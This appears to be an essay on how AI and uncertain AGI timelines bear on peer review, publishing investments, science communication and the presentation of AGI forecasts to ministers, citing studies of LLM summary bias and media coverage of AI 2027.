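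Munger's argument against banning AI for authors also applies to reviewers. They are at least as tempted to use it, since reviewing is unpaid and usually anonymous, and journals can't prove that they did either. Munger hopes that more money and prestige will make people want to do the reviewing themselves. That might work at a few journals, but if submissions everywhere keep doubling every two years, the same number of reviewers would face four times as many papers by the end of 2030.

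*Fighting Fire with Fire* starts from this shortage, which forces a journal near its capacity to accept longer delays or lower standards. It argues that journals should use AI openly, under rules they set and test. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science* goes further and wants to redesign the evaluation of research from scratch instead of adjusting the present system. Seki (2026) replies most directly to the case for human review in *How will paper peer review change in the age of AI*. Seki argues that most objections to AI reviewers concern what they can do today, but academic publishing changes so slowly that any reform should suit the AI that will exist when it takes effect.

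Seki is right about the objections based on ability. "Irreplaceably human" is a strong phrase for work that AI may do better within a few years, and the editors' argument about human taste would be much weaker if models acquired it. Two other reasons for human review could still apply after AGI. A community may want people to decide which questions deserve its attention, because that depends on what the community cares about. It may also want a named person to answer for a decision to publish, as funders do for grants. Neither reason requires two or three people to read every paper. AI could check them all, while an editor reads the disputed cases and a random sample and signs the result.

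Researchers don't seem ready for that yet. In *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026), most astronomers supported AI for routine tasks and for suggesting reviewers under an editor's oversight, but clearly opposed using it throughout the evaluation of manuscripts. Their strongest demand was that journals tell authors when they use AI, which journals can do at any level of automation.

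### Which publishing investments hold up

Some publishing projects are worth funding no matter when AGI arrives, while others earn back their cost only if people still write and review most papers well into the 2040s.

| Investment | If AGI arrives by 2030 | If people still write papers in the 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Open data, with raw files and permission to reuse them | AI can reanalyse everything | Other researchers can check and reuse the work |
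| Provenance: who or what did each step, when and with which version | The main defence against invented evidence | Helps to settle disputes over credit and fraud |
| Versioning of papers, data and code | AI can update results continually | Readers can see what changed and why |
| Preservation, including old software | Keeps what AI can't recreate | Keeps what people can't recreate |
| Submission and editing systems designed for human authors | Soon obsolete | Worth a long contract |
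| Databases and rewards for recruiting human reviewers | Useful for a small number of cases | Essential |
| Detectors of AI writing | Pointless once AI writes most papers | Useful if they keep up with new models |
| Labelling claims by hand | AI can do it later | Useful if journals agree on a standard |

Provenance is the most neglected of the durable investments. Nobody reported which version of the language model was tested for 246 of the records in Gabashvili's collection, about one in nine. A sentence in the original paper would have supplied this, but now even AGI may be unable to work it out. eLife already uses a system called DocMaps to record when a preprint was reviewed, by whom and how it changed. Extending such records to the data and AI tools behind a paper would cost little compared with a new platform.

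The date of AGI affects whether investments that depend on human authors are worth their cost. Suppose an editing platform costs $8 million and would save journals $1 million a year from 2027 to 2036, or until AGI arrives if that is sooner. With a 2% chance of AGI each year, roughly what the LEAP experts' answers imply, the expected savings are about $9.0 million. At 6%, which matches the 58% average of the main forecasts, they fall to $7.2 million, and on Lifland and colleagues' forecast they fall to about $2.6 million. Only the first figure exceeds the $8 million cost. Journals might keep human authors for some years after AGI, which would raise all three figures. A shorter contract is still the simplest protection, because a foundation can renew it in 2030 if people are still writing the papers.

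The archive doesn't need that protection, but it needs funding for longer than ten years, because a gap can destroy what earlier grants paid for. The foundation should therefore endow the archive, or at least find it a permanent host, and rent the journal platform a few years at a time. It should require any platform it rents to deposit every paper, review, dataset and version in the archive, so that the record survives when the platform shuts down.

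## Explaining research and uncertain dates to policymakers and the public

Few ministers or patients read research papers, and fewer people now visit the websites that explain them. VoxDev, a site about economic research on poorer countries, used to get one visit for every 50 times its link appeared in a Google search. It now gets about one for every 200, according to Hanney, in *The future of communicating science*. Hanney, who works there, thinks people are reading AI's answers instead. Part of the fall may come from how Google counts appearances, which now include links in AI overviews. Even so, anyone who explains research has to assume that an AI will retell it to many of its intended readers.

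### How AI changes a finding

AI summaries often make a result sound broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested this on 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They looked for three changes:

- A result about the people studied becomes a claim about people in general.
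- The past tense becomes the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" turns into "the drug reduces pain".
- A finding becomes a recommendation.

The odds of containing a claim of this kind were nearly five times as high for AI summaries of medical articles as for expert summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a claim. When ChatGPT-4o was simply asked to summarise all 100, 65 of its summaries contained one. Instructing it to avoid inaccuracies raised that number to 80.

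Peters and Chin-Yee counted every broadened claim as an error, although the evidence sometimes justifies a general claim. They also tested the models in March 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. Even then, the Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the original abstracts, which suggests that developers can fix the problem.

*Faithful by Design* (July 2026) found that three models summarising clinical trials still regularly added claims that could not be traced to the trial record. They averaged 2.29 out of 3 for factual accuracy and tended to present results favourably. Only one person scored the 51 pairs of texts, so this is weak evidence about how common the errors are.

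An AI can also mislead by repeating an abstract faithfully. Models often can't get past a journal's paywall, so the abstract may be all they can read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly each section of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the article's main result. In six of the journals, the discussion was less confident than the abstract. The humanities and social science journals showed no clear difference. All eight journals belong to one publisher, and only one model did the rating. Thelwall didn't check its ratings against human readers', arguing that what matters is how an AI reads the claim before passing it on.

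### What readers understand and what they trust

Despite these errors, readers can learn more from AI than from an expert's summary. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 Americans without medical training six reviews of medical evidence each. For three of them, participants read a plain-language summary by an expert. For the other three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote them a personalized summary. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the chatbot. Twenty-seven people did better with the chatbot and 13 did worse.

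Participants always used the chatbot second, so practice may explain part of the gain. The chance to ask questions may also have mattered more than the summary. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 AI summaries with 18 human ones in a randomised trial with no chatbot conversation. Chan and colleagues report that AI matched or beat people on readability and informativeness in that trial, but another experiment found that readers understood AI summaries less well.

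Readers are poor judges of whether they have understood. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, people's ratings of a summary had almost no relation to their comprehension scores. The ratings also couldn't reveal a drawback of personalized summaries. When GPT-5.2 received a profile of the reader, a check against medical papers confirmed 51% of the explanations it added, down from 64% without the profile. The check used only five short extracts per claim, so some of the unconfirmed explanations were probably true.

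Scientists like simplified text too. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other technical fields found the AI-simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements. But the AI had replaced terms such as "NP-hard" with loose paraphrases, and experts had to restore the precision. AI can also make text harder to read. In *Not too long do read* (2025), AI-written one-sentence summaries scored as harder to read than the abstracts they came from, while researchers' own scored slightly easier.

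Trust depends partly on who readers think wrote the text. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM or Human?* that people with expertise in machine learning couldn't reliably tell AI-written abstracts from human ones, but that their guesses about who wrote an abstract significantly affected how they judged it. A ministry or charity that wants to know whether its summaries work should therefore ask readers questions about the content, because satisfaction scores are of very little use for this.

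### Abstracts and communicators before and after AGI

The easiest improvement is to put a study's limits in the same sentence as its result, since an AI may pass on only that sentence. In a hypothetical drug trial, researchers could write, "Among 240 patients aged 65 to 80 at two hospitals, the drug lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg over six months." An AI could still shorten this to "the drug lowers blood pressure", but it would have to remove the limits to do so. "The drug is effective in older people" already omits the study's size, setting and duration. Authors should also check that the abstract is no more confident than the discussion, and publish under a licence that lets AI read the whole paper.

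This advice holds whether AGI comes early or late. An AGI in 2030 would presumably no longer exaggerate the research it summarizes, but it couldn't report a limitation that the researchers never recorded.

The date of AGI matters much more for jobs. Hanney recommends that communicators spend the years until 2030 selecting the best work from a very large number of papers, keeping reviews up to date, making long podcasts and films with real people, and reaching readers directly, for example by email. By 2040, when Hanney assumes AGI will exist, AI would do most of the explaining. People might still want to hear about science from a person, much as they watch human chess players even though computers play better.

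That preference would support some presenters and writers, but probably far fewer than the need for explanation does now. An institution that expects AGI by 2030 should hire communicators for two or three years at a time, and have them write summaries of its research and correct errors in chatbots' descriptions of it. If AGI comes after 2050, permanent posts are the better choice, because it takes years to build an audience and a reputation for accuracy.

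### Why people hear a year as a deadline

Journalists were removing the qualifications from forecasts, as from findings, long before chatbots. A forecaster who says "2030" may mean a median, but Toby Ord argues in the Forethought essay that most listeners hear a deadline and may complain once it passes that nothing has happened. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, they write off the forecaster and often everyone associated with the forecast. The damage would be greatest if AGI came late, because the people who had warned about it would already have lost their influence.

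When the scenario *AI 2027* was published, the year in its title was earlier than the median forecasts of two of its authors. Drafting began in January 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027, and AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) confirms that the story's timing roughly followed it. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues clarified in a November 2025 note that 2027 was only the most likely year at publication.

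The note didn't prevent a second round of errors. At the end of December, the group published a new forecasting model with later dates, and several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed the end of the world. TechCentral.ie described the forecast date as a "deadline" in its headline, *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026). The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave 2034 as the revised prediction for superintelligence, but also quoted Kokotajlo's own forecast of "around 2030".

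In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project listed mistakes in news coverage of its forecasts. Some outlets had implied that the group was once confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Others had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look much bigger. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Reporters apparently took the 2034 figure from the model's website, which at first displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions, and mistook it for Kokotajlo's. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't made its medians prominent.

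Kokotajlo's forecast soon moved earlier again. In April 2026, he and his colleagues moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, which put his around the middle of 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's dates slightly earlier still in August. Yet on 12 October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Both years were wrong, and the news was nine months old. The article appeared on a minor website, but a chatbot that searches the web could easily repeat it to someone who asks what Kokotajlo thinks.

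Four weeks later, the group published its earliest forecast since the scenario, in a post by Lifland and colleagues whose full title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The post gives TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the title may well cause the same trouble in January 2028.

### Whether a range lets officials choose

A minister who hears "some time between 2029 and 2126", which is roughly Ord's 80% interval, can choose 2060 and do nothing. Ord expects many ministers to react this way, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. A single year is harder to ignore. On AXRP, Lifland makes a related case for detailed scenarios, arguing that vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones make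 people think events through.

There is little sign that giving people an early date makes them act. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told groups of them that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave another group no date. Support for retraining or a universal basic income barely changed in any group. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable. Ministers may react differently, and an early date is more believable now than in 2024. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also found little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI had increased public interest in regulating it.

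Officials can avoid both problems by asking for the probability that AGI arrives within periods they already plan for. Ord did this with Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. The numbers are out of date, but in this format a minister who prefers the late dates would have to disregard the 28% chance listed with them. Officials may still not act on the probabilities, so they should agree beforehand what they will do if the chance within one term passes, say, 20%.

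Giving a year without a probability is the worst way to communicate an uncertain date. Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* couldn't establish how likely the company thought this was. Anthropic's phrase "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but its other statements were less clear. If the date passes without such AI, critics will call the prediction false, and the company can reply that it was only a possibility.

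### A forecast for a minister

The weights that gave a 58% chance of AGI by 2040 can also supply figures for an earlier and a later date.

| Forecast | Weight | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 3 | 72% | 90% | 94% |
| Ord | 1 | 20% | 55% | 65% |
| Erdil | 3 | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 1 | 8% | 27% | 43% |
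| LEAP experts | 1 | 6% | 22% | 40% |
| **Weighted average** | | **36%** | **58%** | **69%** |

Most of these are estimates between or beyond published figures, and the LEAP numbers for 2030 are little more than guesses. The same weights give a 28% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI, the chance by 2040 falls from 58% to (58 − 28) ÷ (100 − 28), or about 42%.

The minister doesn't need the table, and the figures should be rounded so that they don't look more precise than they are. The definition has to stay, because survey answers can move by decades when the wording changes, as Sarma and colleagues found. A suitable statement would be:

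> Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as skilled people, whether or not employers are using it yet. There is about a 35% chance that it will exist by the end of 2030, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 and a 70% chance by the end of 2050. It may also never arrive. Experts disagree widely, and the main forecasts for 2040 range from 22% to 90%. These figures assume that governments and companies do not deliberately slow AI down for long. A one-year delay would lower the 2030 figure by about four percentage points and the others by one or two. The 2030 figure should rise if independent evaluators find by the end of 2027 that AI is choosing and running most of a leading company's research, and fall if they find that progress has stopped accelerating. If 2028 ends without AGI and nothing else has changed, the chance of AGI by 2040 will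 drop to about 40%. That would not prove this forecast wrong, because the chance of AGI by then is only about 28%.
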